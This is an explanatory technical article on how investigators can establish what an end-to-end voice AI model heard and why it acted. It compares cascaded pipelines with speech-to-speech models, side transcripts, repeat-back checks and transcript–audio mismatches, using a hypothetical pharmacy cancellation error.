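# Observability of End-to-End Voice and Multimodal AI: Establishing What a Model Heard and Why It Acted

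## From a chain of components to one model: what can still be seen

A voice assistant is software that takes a spoken request, works out what to do and answers aloud. Businesses use them to handle phone calls for reservations, orders and customer support, and ChatGPT offers one through its Voice button. For years developers built these assistants as a chain, or cascade, of three models. A speech recognition (ASR) model turned the caller's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesis model read the reply aloud. Newer assistants can instead use a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without requiring a text step in between. A full-duplex model also listens while it speaks.

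A cascade leaves text at every joint, and someone who investigates a bad call can read that text. A speech-to-speech model need not leave any, so the investigator has to infer what the model heard and why it acted. ("Heard" is shorthand here. To say that a model heard "fifteen" means that the computation behind its response carried the information "fifteen", and implies nothing about experience.)

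In a hypothetical call, a patient with two strengths of the same tablet on order tells a pharmacy's automated phone agent, "Cancel the fifteen milligram, not the fifty." The agent cancels the fifty. When the patient complains, the pharmacy checks its log and finds "Cancel the fifty milligram, not the fifteen." The log matches the cancellation but not what the patient said. How strongly that match suggests the agent misheard the patient depends on which kind of system took the call.

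### Two meanings of observability

Engineers use the word "observability" for the general problem of judging a system's inside from its outside, and they use it in two senses.

The older sense comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state, whatever course the system has taken. For a simple linear system with a state $x$ of $n$ numbers and an output $y$,

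$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t,$$

there is an exact test: the system is observable when the matrix that stacks $C, CA, CA^2, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ on top of one another has rank $n$. Take a cart that rolls along a track at constant speed, so that its state is a position and a speed. Two position readings a second apart give the speed as well, and the cart is observable. If the only instrument is a speedometer, two carts at different places with the same speed give identical readings for ever, and more speedometer data will never separate them.

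In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) ask the same question about language models. They treat the state as a sliding window of the last $c$ tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step the model adds the token it has just produced and drops the oldest. After $c$ steps the window contains only the model's own output, so anyone who has the output has the state. Before that, an observer also needs the opening prompt. The result does not hold when there is a system prompt, which contains operator instructions that the user cannot see, because several different internal histories can then produce the same words.

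A text model is observable in Liu and colleagues' sense because the record contains everything that went into it. The next word alone reveals little, since, as they also point out, infinitely many internal states could have led to it. But the text record of a voice call omits some of the input. OpenAI says in its guide *Managing GPT-Live sessions* that the context of its newest voice model includes "audio tokens that don't appear in the transcript". For an investigator who has only the transcript, those tokens play roughly the same role as the hidden prompt. Liu and colleagues do not prove this about phone calls, but the logic of their theorem carries over fairly directly.

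Programmers use the word in a more practical sense. OpenTelemetry is a project that supplies observability tools, and its *Observability primer* describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. The application has to emit the data that answers those questions, in the form of logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate) and traces. A trace records one request's path through all the services that handle it, and consists of spans, one for each unit of work.

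Tracing works well when the interesting events happen between components, where a programmer can add instrumentation. In a speech-to-speech model, the choice between "fifteen" and "fifty" happens inside a single span. A complete trace would show that a model request began, ended and returned an instruction to cancel the fifty.

An audit of the pharmacy call needs observability in the software sense to establish the order of events. But the patient's complaint is about the model's internal state, so the evidence has to meet the standard from control theory. The pharmacy needs to recover only one part of that state, the dose the model heard, so a weaker version of the standard, functional observability, is enough. It requires only that the outputs determine one chosen quantity. If the same record could have come from either a model that heard "fifteen" or one that heard "fifty", it fails this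 test, and collecting more records of the same kind will not help.

### The cascade

Suppose first that the pharmacy runs a cascade. The caller's audio goes to the speech recognition model, which returns text. The pharmacy's software passes that text to a language model, together with the instructions and the conversation so far. The language model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function, here one that cancels an order. The software runs the function and returns the result to the language model, which writes a confirmation. The speech synthesis model then converts the confirmation to audio.

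OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* recommends a chain of components to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. They can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model answers, and hold back speech until the workflow has an approved reply.

The transcript in a cascade is exactly what the language model received, so it is an accurate record of the model's input even when it gets the caller's words wrong. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, therefore instructs graders not to mark an assistant down for acting on "Kim" if the caller said "Kin" but the transcript has "Kim".

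In the pharmacy case, this is nearly enough to explain the error. The recognition model swapped the two doses, and the language model followed the text it received. An investigator can send the same line to the language model again and see whether it cancels the dose of fifty again. Because the recognition model is itself a neural network, the investigator may not learn why it made two opposite errors in one short sentence, but still knows which component failed.

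### Why developers give up the text

Speed is one reason to replace a cascade of components with one model, because each stage of a cascade has to wait for some output from the stage before it. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes its responses as slow and stilted, with information lost between models.

Interruptions are harder still. When a caller talks over the assistant or changes course mid-sentence, one model in a cascade may be processing outdated text while another speaks a reply to it, and the developer has to write code to handle this. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), a customer whose agents talk to patients reports that dropping the cascade removed 23,000 lines of code. Speak, a language-tutoring company, found almost 80% fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier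 turn-based systems. These are early results from customers the vendor chose to quote, though the direction of the results is plausible.

Transcripts also lose tone. A firm "yes, cancel it" and a doubtful one produce the same text, so a language model that receives only the transcript cannot treat them differently. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests for this with VoxParity, in which each scenario has the same words in two deliveries that call for different actions. A system that receives only the shared transcript scores zero by construction on a strict count that requires the right action both times. The argument for direct audio is therefore sound in principle, but in the test's main comparison only 11 of 23 systems, including one of the seven production realtime agents, acted on the audio beyond what the words explained.

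Better understanding of the words seems a weaker reason to replace a cascade with a single model. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 systems on speech translation, including five language models that take speech directly and 12 cascades. Cascades were the most reliable overall, although one of the direct models, Voxtral, matched or beat the best of them in many settings. The study covers only translation, with models of under 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how the largest commercial systems perform on customer service calls. It does suggest that developers leave the cascade more to improve the conversation than to improve accuracy.

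### One model and no text in between

A language model first replaces each token of typed text with a vector, a long list of numbers, and all later steps operate on vectors. Audio, or anything else that software can turn into vectors of the right size, can therefore go in directly where words would go.

Digital audio is a stream of air pressure measurements. A common format for voice services, and the default on GPT-Live's WebSocket connections, uses 24,000 measurements a second. In the designs that Papi and colleagues describe, an audio encoder condenses this stream into a much shorter sequence of vectors. An adapter, usually a small network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The encoder often comes from a speech recognition system such as Whisper, but the language model receives the encoder's vectors through the adapter, never the text that Whisper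 would have produced from them.

Other models turn sound into discrete audio tokens. A network cuts the audio into short frames and represents each frame with entries from fixed tables, much as a text model uses entries from a vocabulary. Moshi, an open full-duplex model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses 12.5 frames a second and eight tokens per frame, or 100 tokens a second. The patient's sentence lasts perhaps three seconds and becomes about 300 tokens, none of which stands for a word. Much of the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty" lies in the stress and the last syllable, which span two or three frames at this rate.

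From there the model computes its response. Training pushes it towards good replies and correct tool calls, and it can produce both without writing down what the caller said. Its activations, the numbers it computes internally, may well contain something equivalent to the words, but the process doesn't output a readable copy.

OpenAI sells a model of this kind through its Realtime API, an interface for live audio. The model works directly with sound, keeps track of the conversation and makes tool calls. The pharmacy would get the tool call as structured data naming the function and the order to cancel. It would get a transcript of the patient's words only if a developer had switched on input transcription, as OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* notes. A separate transcription model, which the developer picks from OpenAI's list, produces that transcript.

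This kind of text is a side transcript, which the responding model never reads. In the cascade, the logged line "Cancel the fifty milligram, not the fifteen" was the instruction that the language model acted on. With a speech-to-speech model, the same line is a second model's interpretation of the same audio, and investigators have to measure how often it agrees with the responding model's interpretation.

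### A voice model with a backend

GPT-Live-1 reached ChatGPT on 8 July 2026 and OpenAI's developer interface on 10 September. It is full-duplex, meaning it takes in sound continuously while producing its own. According to OpenAI, it decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or invoke a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that separate checks run on the inputs and outputs during the call and can steer or interrupt the response, so an odd silence may come from one of these checks rather than from the voice model.

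GPT-Live-1 also delegates reasoning and most tool use to a separate backend model, and it can go on talking while the backend works. Developers can have OpenAI run the backend and pass it the conversation context, or they can run it from their own application. According to OpenAI, an application that runs the backend itself has to assemble the request from transcripts and its own records.

Text therefore re-enters the system at a different point. In a cascade, the caller's speech is converted to text before it reaches the only model that makes decisions. GPT-Live-1, by contrast, processes the sound and decides that the backend should act before the backend receives any text. The backend generally works without the sound. OpenAI warns developers that delegation does not automatically send audio to it. If the pharmacy runs its own backend on transcripts, the log line may again be the text that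 led to the cancellation, even if GPT-Live-1 heard "fifteen".

An investigator can learn a fair amount from the session. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 "natively provides ASR transcripts and response text". These arrive as fragments with approximate times. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether the input transcript comes from the same computation that drives the response. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the details of the architecture among the things OpenAI did not disclose at the July launch.

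OpenAI can also store a stereo recording, with the caller in one channel and the assistant in the other. The developer must turn on storage before the call starts, and the recording stays available for 30 days. If the context becomes more than 90% full during a long call, the service starts a replacement voice engine that receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, some of which may be summarized. Late in such a call, the model may therefore have only a paraphrase of the patient's earlier words.

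The table compares what the three designs expose to the business that runs the line, using OpenAI's products for the two newer ones.

| | Cascade | Speech-to-speech model (Realtime API) | Full-duplex model with backend (GPT-Live-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input audio | If the application saves it | If the application saves it | If the application saves it, or through optional storage (off by default, 30 days) |
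| Text of the input | The exact text that the language model received | Optional side transcript from a separate model | Transcript fragments; the audio tokens do not appear in them |
| Reasoning | Whatever reasoning text the language model returns | No text step required between sound and response | Whatever the backend returns; the voice model's own choices need not pass through text |
| Tool calls | Yes, from the language model | Yes, from the voice model | Yes, from the backend |
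| Output text | The exact text that the synthesis model received | Transcript of the speech | Transcript fragments of the speech |
| Output audio | If the application saves it | If the application saves it | If the application saves it, or through optional storage |

Tool calls remain visible in every design, because a function in the pharmacy's own software cannot run without a structured request. Moving to one model harms the text record of the input most.

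### Who is looking

The table shows what the pharmacy can see, and other parties can see more or less. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for these differences. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the system, including the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations. Grey-box access covers only some of this, such as certain activations or next-token probabilities. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and deployment details.

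One of their objections to black-box audits applies closely to voice systems. An auditor who has only inputs and outputs cannot study a system's components separately. A pharmacy with a cascade avoids this problem because it controls the connections between components and can test the recognition model alone. If the pharmacy rents a speech-to-speech model instead, there is only one component, so it cannot test recognition separately.

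The meanings of these terms vary somewhat. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for a business that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts and tool traces but not the weights. It classes a regulator who arrives later from outside as having black-box access. By this usage the pharmacy is a grey-box investigator, but it has only black-box access to the voice model itself under either definition, because its logs don't record what happens inside the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party auditors also often get only black-box access to the leading models, and only at the developer's discretion.

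### What the pharmacy would have to find out

The patient's complaint contains three questions, and it is easy to let one line in a log answer all of them.

The microphone, the phone network and perhaps some noise filtering changed the patient's speech before it reached the model. A recording from the patient's end would show what the patient said, but establishing what the model heard requires a recording of the audio as the model received it. The pharmacy has that recording only if somebody arranged for it before the call.

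In a cascade, the log line shows what the language model took the sound to mean, even though the line is wrong. With a speech-to-speech model, the line would be the same whether the responding model made the transcription model's mistake or heard the patient perfectly.

The model may have cancelled the fifty because it misheard the dose. It may also have heard "fifteen" and gone wrong afterwards, by putting the wrong order into the tool call or giving too much weight to something earlier in the conversation. If GPT-Live-1 took the call, the voice model may have heard correctly while a backend acted on a faulty transcript. In each case, the patient loses the same prescription and the pharmacy's log contains the same line.

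## The input transcript and what the model actually heard

If a speech-to-speech model took the pharmacy call, a different model probably wrote the log line "Cancel the fifty milligram, not the fifteen". How useful that line is to an investigator depends on how the voice service makes its transcripts, and on how often the transcriber and the model that cancelled the order mishear the same words.

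### How OpenAI produces the transcript

When a developer turns on the side transcript in OpenAI's Realtime API, the recognition model runs asynchronously, so the responding model does not wait for it. The pharmacy may therefore receive the tool call that cancels the order before it receives the transcript that is supposed to explain the call.

In its API reference, OpenAI describes this transcription as "not native to the model" and advises developers to treat the text as "guidance of input audio content rather than precisely what the model heard". A business that files the text as a record of what its agent heard is using it against OpenAI's advice.

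Developers can tune the recognition model by specifying the expected language or providing a list of likely words or a short prompt. A pharmacy, for example, might list its medicines so that the transcript spells their names correctly. These settings affect only the transcription, so they can improve the log without improving how well the agent understands the audio. If the agent keeps mishearing one drug name, a better log would make the problem harder to spot.

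A developer can also request log probabilities, which record the probability the recognition model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. If "fifteen" and "fifty" were almost equally likely, the log probabilities would probably show it. The pharmacy would then know that the sound was hard for the recognition model, and would have reason to suspect that the responding model had trouble too.

Some developers use a recognition model from another company instead. Royi, in *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, describes a Hebrew voice agent built on LiveKit, a platform for voice applications. The agent's replies suggested that OpenAI's voice model understood the speech, but much of the transcript was wrong or gibberish. LiveKit can send every frame of incoming audio to both the voice model and a separate recognition model. Royi set this up but still saw bad text because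 LiveKit's dashboard kept displaying OpenAI's transcription. With OpenAI's transcription turned off, the second recognition model supplied correct transcripts to Royi's own code, but the dashboard showed no user text. Anyone investigating an incident with such a dashboard has to find out which recognition model produced the text.

### What Google documents

Google's Gemini Live API has a similar option. If a developer enables input transcription when the session starts, a transcript of the input arrives alongside the model's audio. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* gives sample code for this, but neither the instructions nor the sample code specifies which model writes the transcript.

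Google's *Live API* reference says the server sends the input transcription independently of its other messages and in no guaranteed order. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference* calls the transcription "independent of the model turn" and explains that this means only that the two have no implied order. The phrase therefore doesn't establish that another model produces the transcription. A separate recognition model would behave this way, but a single model with two output streams could too.

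Some of Google's wording does point to a separate model. Google describes the custom vocabulary setting as a way to bias "the speech recognition model". It also describes the transcript of the agent's speech, but not the caller's, as part of the generated output. This evidence is weak because Google also sells a dedicated transcription model that uses the same settings, and it may have written the description of the vocabulary setting for that product.

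The most direct answer comes from Google's developer forum, where a developer complained in July 2026 that the transcript kept getting the name of an email service wrong (*[Bug] Gemini Live inputTranscription replaces known brand "MailerSend" with unrelated terms*). Someone replied that "The ASR runs independently from system instructions" and suggested a separate speech recognition service if accuracy is critical. That person offered to log a feature request "on our end", so the reply probably came from Google, although a forum answer carries less weight than documentation. Gemini's input transcript is very likely a side transcript too, but Google's descriptions of the setting include no warning as plain as OpenAI's.

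A dedicated transcription model can also edit what a speaker said. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* calls the finished text "the model's authoritative transcription". Here "the model" is the transcriber, and "authoritative" distinguishes its final text from the provisional text it sends while someone is still speaking. The text is verbatim by default, but an optional "smart" mode removes false starts and resolves spoken self-corrections. Suppose the pharmacy used that mode for its logs and a patient said, "Cancel the fifty, sorry, the fifteen." The log could read "Cancel the fifteen." An agent that acted on the first number would then appear to have misheard it, when it had missed the correction.

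### Wrong transcripts alongside correct replies

*Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), an OpenAI programming tutorial, gives an example of a mismatch. The transcript read "I had otoo accident", but the voice model answered, "Got it, you had an auto accident".

Gemini users report the same kind of error. In the Google forum thread *Gemini Live API*, a developer reports saying "My wifi doesn't work" and finding "My wife isn't well" in the transcript, although the model responded correctly to the wifi problem. Others in the thread describe similar trouble with later versions, up to Gemini 3.8 Live. In another thread, *Live API Input Transcription Stops After ~100 Chunks Despite Audio Processing Continuing*, a user reports that the transcript stopped during long stretches of speech, but the model could still recall what was said after that point. These are users'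 own accounts, and nobody else appears to have checked them against recordings.

A correct reply is also weaker evidence of correct hearing than these users tend to assume. An agent set up to handle internet faults is likely to mention wifi even when the audio is unclear. The developer who reported the MailerSend errors saw "Mailgun", "Mediusent" and "medicine" in the transcript, although the agent pronounced the name correctly. But the session's instructions contained the name several times, so the agent could have taken it from there with only a rough match in the audio.

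These cases show that the two models can disagree, but not how often they do. The sample is also skewed, because users notice a bad transcript when the agent's reply contradicts it. When both models make the same mistake, the log and the reply agree, so users have no discrepancy to report. The pharmacy's log agrees with the cancellation in the same way.

### What a wrong transcript is worth as evidence

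The pharmacy wants to know how likely it is that the agent misheard the dose, given that the transcript has it wrong. If $M$ stands for the responding model mishearing an item and $T$ for the transcript being wrong about it, then

$$P(M \mid T) = \frac{P(M \text{ and } T)}{P(T)}.$$

The numerator is the joint error rate, the share of items that both the responding model and the transcriber get wrong. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 items, with each model mishearing 5% of them. It shows the case where their errors are independent, then the case where both are wrong on 3% of all items.

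| Invented example | Independent errors | Both wrong on 3% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 25 | 300 |
| Only the transcript wrong | 475 | 200 |
| Only the responding model wrong | 475 | 200 |
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,300 |
| Chance that the model misheard, if the transcript is wrong | 5% | 60% |
| Chance that the model misheard, if the transcript is right | 5% | about 2% |

With independent errors, a wrong transcript leaves the chance that the model misheard at 5%, the same as before anyone opened the log. With overlapping errors, that chance rises to 60%, even though each model is equally accurate in both columns. When two models each have a 5% error rate, the rate at which both are wrong together can be anything from zero to 5%, so the chance that the model misheard, given a wrong transcript, can be anything from zero to 100%. The pharmacy therefore can't work out from separate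 accuracy figures, however good, how much its log line reveals about what the model heard.

The pharmacy also knows that the agent cancelled the wrong order, which is itself evidence of a mishearing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent that mishears the dose always cancels the wrong order, and one that hears it correctly does so 1% of the time because of a later mistake. The cancellation alone then raises the chance of a mishearing from 5% to 84%. If transcription errors are independent of the agent's mishearings, the chance stays at 84% whether the transcript is right or wrong. If they overlap as in the second column, a wrong transcript raises it to over 99% and a correct one lowers it to about 68%.

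The chance of a mishearing also depends on the rate of later slips. If that rate were 5% instead of 1%, the chance of a mishearing given the cancellation alone would be only 51%. The calculation assumes that slips are independent of the transcript, which is false if a backend model acts on that text.

The errors are probably not independent, because both models receive the same speech. A bad phone line or a swallowed syllable affects both, and "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy for any listener to confuse. But the responding model can use the whole conversation, while the transcriber works mostly from the sound, which could explain why one model produced "auto" and the other "otoo". The joint rate presumably varies with the language, the line and the kind of item.

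Published joint error rates seem to be rare. OpenAI gives no figure with its warning, and Google gives none where it describes its transcripts. Any figure would also soon be out of date, because it would apply to only one pair of transcription and voice models. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-Realtime voice model on 20 January 2027 and several of the transcription models on its list, including GPT-4o Transcribe, on 26 February 2027.

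The pharmacy could try to measure its own rate with test calls in which it knows the dose. It would also have to establish what the responding model heard in each call, which the side transcript cannot show. Developers have several substitutes for the side transcript that may come closer to showing this.

### Asking the responding model to transcribe

In OpenAI's tutorial, the model that answers the caller also transcribes the caller's speech. In this method, called out-of-band transcription, the developer's software sends a second request over the same connection after the caller's turn. The request asks for text only, includes its own instructions, and has a setting that keeps the result out of the live conversation, so the caller never hears it. The software can give the model the whole session as context or only selected turns.

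The same weights process the same audio, so sounds that the model tends to confuse in conversation should also tend to confuse it during transcription. Its transcription errors should therefore overlap with the agent's errors more than a separate recognition model's would. OpenAI lists reduced mismatch among the potential advantages.

But the transcript comes from a new inference, which runs the model again under different instructions. In OpenAI's example, the agent is instructed to act as a calm and empathetic insurance representative who works through a claim. The second request makes the same model a "strict transcription engine" that must not guess, correct or reply. An agent trying to complete a claim may interpret an unclear sound in the way that is most useful for the claim, while a model told to be literal may not. If the pharmacy's out-of-band transcript had "fifteen", it would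 show that the model could get the right dose from that audio, but the agent could still have heard "fifty" when it cancelled the order.

Earlier turns can improve the transcript but weaken it as evidence. OpenAI's sample instructions let the model use them to resolve ambiguities, such as an unclear word that the caller spelled out earlier. If an investigator sends the request later with the full session, the context also contains the agent's reply. If that reply is "I've cancelled the fifty", the model may well transcribe unclear audio as "fifty". Restricting the request to the caller's last turn avoids this but also removes context that the agent had at the time.

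The method also costs more than OpenAI's separate transcription model. OpenAI estimated that it costs 3 to 5 times as much when each request includes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when each request includes the full session, because the session keeps growing. These ratios come from the tutorial's example sessions in November 2025, at the prices of models that OpenAI is now retiring. If the ratios are still similar, a business might use the method only for turns that lead to an action, such as a cancellation.

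Some Gemini developers get a similar text from the live response. They instruct the model to pass the caller's words to a tool, and the software logs what arrives. One participant in the *Gemini Live API* thread says that this produced correct Chinese where the transcript had Japanese or Korean. This text is closer to the model's actions than text from a second run, but it still depends on how the instruction is worded. According to the thread, when the instruction was simply to transmit the words, the model sent almost the same text as the faulty transcript. Instructing it to correct the words from context first worked better, but the resulting text is no longer meant to be exactly what the caller said.

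### Having the model repeat what it heard

A simpler check is repeat-back, in which the agent says aloud what it understood. OpenAI instructs its sample insurance agent to repeat policy numbers and confirm the caller's details. The pharmacy's agent could have asked, "You want me to cancel the fifty milligram?" and the patient could have said no. This safeguard doesn't depend on knowing what the model heard, because the patient compares the question with what they want.

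Repeat-back is less reliable as a measurement. Brückner (2026), in *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, reports that Parloa, a voice-agent vendor, tested GPT-Live-1 throughout its preview phase and at first relied partly on repeat-back to judge whether the model had caught details that have to be exact. Repeat-back scores were clearly lower than scores for the transcript GPT-Live-1 supplies, especially for codes.

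Brückner illustrates the difference with an imagined airline call. The caller gives the booking reference AB7K42. The model captures it correctly and the backend has the right value, but the agent reads it back as AB7K4. Someone who heard only the confirmation would think the model had misheard the caller, when the error was in its speech output.

Repeat-back accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Under Parloa's earlier, simpler prompts, it was as much as 40 percentage points lower in some tests, especially on numbers and codes. Since a prompt doesn't change what is in the recording, the simplest explanation is that the model often had the information but failed to say it, though telling the model to expect a code might also help it hear one. Either way, two businesses with different prompts could get very different scores from the same model.

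Parloa still had to rely on repeat-back for GPT-Realtime, because the model provided no native input transcript in Parloa's setup. Separate tests of GPT-Realtime's tool calls produced similar results, which is some evidence that repeat-back is not always misleading. The evidence is limited because two tests can have similar totals but fail on different items.

Repeat-back also changes the call it is supposed to measure. Once the agent has said "fifty", that word is part of the conversation and can influence what the agent does next. If nobody built repeat-back into the call, an investigator can't add it afterwards.

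### The transcript that comes with GPT-Live-1

GPT-Live-1 supplies its own transcript of the caller as a series of events, each with a fragment of text. OpenAI cautions in its guide to managing sessions that delivery can be uneven and that a gap may come from a network delay, so a word can be missing from the transcript at a given moment even though the model heard it. No event marks the end of a turn, so the pharmacy's software has to decide which fragments belong to one sentence.

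OpenAI explains the format and timing of these events but does not name the model that produces them. The session settings cover the voice model, its instructions, the conversation history, the voice, delegation and storage, but they do not include a choice of transcription model, as the Realtime API's do. OpenAI's phrase "natively provides ASR transcripts" could mean that the voice model writes out text as it listens, or that OpenAI runs a recognition model beside it as part of the product, in which case the text is another side transcript.

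Parloa's tests offer some indirect evidence that the transcript reflects what the model heard. In earlier preview versions, GPT-Live-1 passed a separate text field to the developer's software whenever it delegated a task. In the English and German code tests, that field matched the transcript once the testers had standardized case and punctuation. Brückner therefore treats the transcript as the best measure of what the model captured, and counts it as a speech failure when the transcript is correct but the model repeats the code back wrong.

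The transcript and the delegated text could also match because a recognition model inside the product wrote both. They would then agree however badly the voice model had heard the caller, and some of the failed repeat-backs would be ordinary mishearings. Mishearing is unlikely to explain all the failures, because better prompts brought a gain of up to 40 points, but the errors that remained may or may not be mishearings.

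The uncertainty matters less for a backend that works from the transcript, because the transcript is its actual input. It still applies to the voice model's own behavior, including what it says and when it delegates. Resolving it would require access to the model's activations or a clearer statement from OpenAI.

### Where GPT-Live-1's transcript goes wrong

Parloa also compared the transcript with what callers had said. It gave the same telephone-like audio to GPT-Live-1, to dedicated speech recognition systems from Azure and Deepgram, and, as an older reference, to GPT-Realtime. The audio contained strings of digits, codes that could mix letters and digits, and ordinary requests such as booking a restaurant for five people. There were around 20,000 samples each in English and German. Spanish, French and Japanese had around 3,000 each, and Brückner regards those results as directional.

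For ordinary speech, the testers used word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. For digits and codes, they checked whether the model had captured the complete value, so one wrong character made the whole item wrong. The table gives the difference between GPT-Live-1 and the dedicated systems in percentage points. For Spanish, French and Japanese, the comparison is with the strongest dedicated system.

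| Language | Ordinary speech | Digits | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Within about 3 | Within about 1 to 2 | Between Azure and Deepgram |
| German | Within about 3 | Within about 1 to 2 | About 9 to 21 behind |
| Spanish | Within about 3.5 | Similar to English and German | About 11 to 18 behind |
| French | Within about 3.5 | About 11 to 12 behind | About 11 to 18 behind |
| Japanese | Within about 3.5 | About 11 to 12 behind | About 11 to 18 behind |

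A French transcript can therefore be unreliable for the order number a caller gave, even if it shows fairly well what the caller wanted. Word error rate hides such failures. Two of the seven words in the pharmacy's log line are wrong, and they alone determined which prescription the patient lost, but they would hardly affect the average across thousands of otherwise correct sentences.

Parloa has a commercial interest in how businesses choose and test voice models, and the results come from its own audio. Parloa repeated the English and German tests on a newer version of the interface and saw no material overall change. But Brückner mostly reports gaps between systems, without the underlying scores, and gives no joint error rate, so we can't use these figures in the calculation above.

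### The same audio with a different result

When Parloa reran parts of its evaluation with the same inputs and configuration, the overall scores stayed consistent, but around 20% of the items changed from correct to incorrect or vice versa. This is the most important finding for a single disputed call. The dedicated recognition systems gave more consistent results on individual items.

A change in 20% of items is large. If two runs have the same accuracy, as many items must become wrong as become right, so 10% changed in each direction and each run got at least 10% wrong. At exactly 90% accuracy, no item would have failed in both runs. Brückner uses 90% as an illustration and doesn't give the actual accuracy for the repeated parts.

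Suppose the pharmacy replays its saved audio to the model, and this time the model hears "fifteen". If GPT-Live-1 took the call, Parloa's result makes that one replay weak evidence that the agent heard "fifteen" the first time. Out-of-band transcription probably has the same weakness, since it also runs the model a second time, although Parloa did not test it. Twenty replays would be more useful than one. If the model heard "fifty" in half of them, a mishearing would be a plausible cause of the cancellation. The pharmacy would have reason to look for the error in a later step if all twenty produced "fifteen".

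## The record of what the model said and what the caller received

Suppose the pharmacy's agent ended the call by confirming what it had done, and the log of its speech reads "I've cancelled the fifty milligram." If the patient heard that sentence and said nothing, the pharmacy could argue that the patient had a chance to correct the mistake. That argument fails if the patient interrupted before the word "fifty", or if the agent's voice said "fifteen" instead.

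In a cascade, the synthesis model reads out existing text, so the log at least contains the agent's script. A speech-to-speech model produces both the text and the sound. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, audio output always comes with a transcript of the model's speech. How much the pharmacy can trust that transcript depends on how the model produces it.

### Writing and speaking at once

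OpenAI says little about how its voice models produce this text, but Kyutai has published the method behind Moshi. Moshi predicts the text of its own speech alongside the sound, a method Kyutai calls an "inner monologue".

*RetroThinker* (2026), a paper that builds on Moshi, describes three streams that the model processes together: the user's audio, the text of Moshi's speech and the audio of Moshi's speech. In each step, which covers one audio frame, a large network takes in all three streams so far and predicts one text token. A smaller network then predicts the eight audio tokens for Moshi's voice, one after another. If $W_s$ is the text token at step $s$, $A_{s,1}, \dots, A_{s,8}$ are the audio tokens that Moshi picks in that step, and $H_s$ is everything before it, then

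$$P(W_s, A_{s,1}, \dots, A_{s,8} \mid H_s) = P(W_s \mid H_s) \prod_{q=1}^{8} P(A_{s,q} \mid H_s, W_s, A_{s,1}, \dots, A_{s,q-1}).$$

Moshi conditions every audio token on the text token, so the text affects the probability of each one. Moshi was trained on a large amount of speech with matching text, and the speech and text it produces usually agree. But it still samples the audio tokens from a probability distribution, and nothing in the method checks the finished audio against the text.

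The inner monologue contains the words Moshi says aloud, and padding whenever there is no new word to write. Despite its name, it is not reasoning. It also contains no text for the user's speech. Kyutai left that out because transcribing the user in real time would be difficult, and because relying on an outside recognition model would defeat the purpose of an end-to-end design. If Moshi had taken the pharmacy call, its text stream would have held only padding while it listened to "Cancel the fifteen milligram, not the fifty," so even the complete stream would give an investigator only Moshi's side of the conversation.

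The relative timing of the text and sound streams determines whether the text should be read as a plan for the speech or as a transcription of it. The stream that runs ahead determines the content of the other, so a developer can use the same trained model as a speech synthesizer by setting the text ahead, or as a speech recognizer by setting the sound ahead. In conversation, Moshi has no delay between the streams and picks the text token first in each step, so its text is closer to a plan than to a transcription.

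The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes other arrangements. SpeechGPT writes a stretch of text and then the corresponding speech, while Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni use separate output channels with a delay between them. A business that receives only the text cannot tell which arrangement produced it.

### When the text and the sound differ

A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-realtime 1.5*, describes one case in which the transcript had the correct code, 100007, but the voice said "10007". A recognizer transcribing the finished audio would probably have dropped the zero too, so the case suggests that the model generated the text separately from the sound. A caller who wrote the number down would have the wrong code, but the log would show that the agent had given the right one.

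In another forum post, *Bug Report*, a developer describes a worse mismatch with GPT-Realtime-2 on 1 June 2026. The agent was helping people choose a device protection plan. After a participant said "Germany", it listed six plans and then offered to cancel a subscription, with an expiry date that nobody had mentioned. The logged transcript stopped at the word "I", just before the offer, so it looked like an ordinary answer that broke off. The developer saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing, with no warning or error signal.

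This is a single unconfirmed report, and OpenAI had not replied to it by August 2026. Several developers described similar behavior in older models in the thread *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, and the developer who started the thread posted recordings and full session logs. In one recording, the voice switches from Russian to Japanese after speaking the transcribed text. Another developer reported no such nonsense since moving to a June 2025 model. The older cases make the 2026 report more believable, but they don't show that GPT-Realtime-2 has the same fault or how common it is.

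The transcript can also contain words that nobody heard. Users in *[Realtime API] Audio is randomly cutting off at the end* found final sentences in their logs that the voice had never spoken, and one complained that the problem had persisted for 16 months. In *Gpt-realtime-2 splits acknowledgment + next-step into separate turns, causing 5-20s caller silence*, a user whose agent kept stopping mid-sentence found that the event that closes each response had the status "incomplete", with a content filter as the reason. A pharmacy that saved only the transcripts would have no record of that reason.

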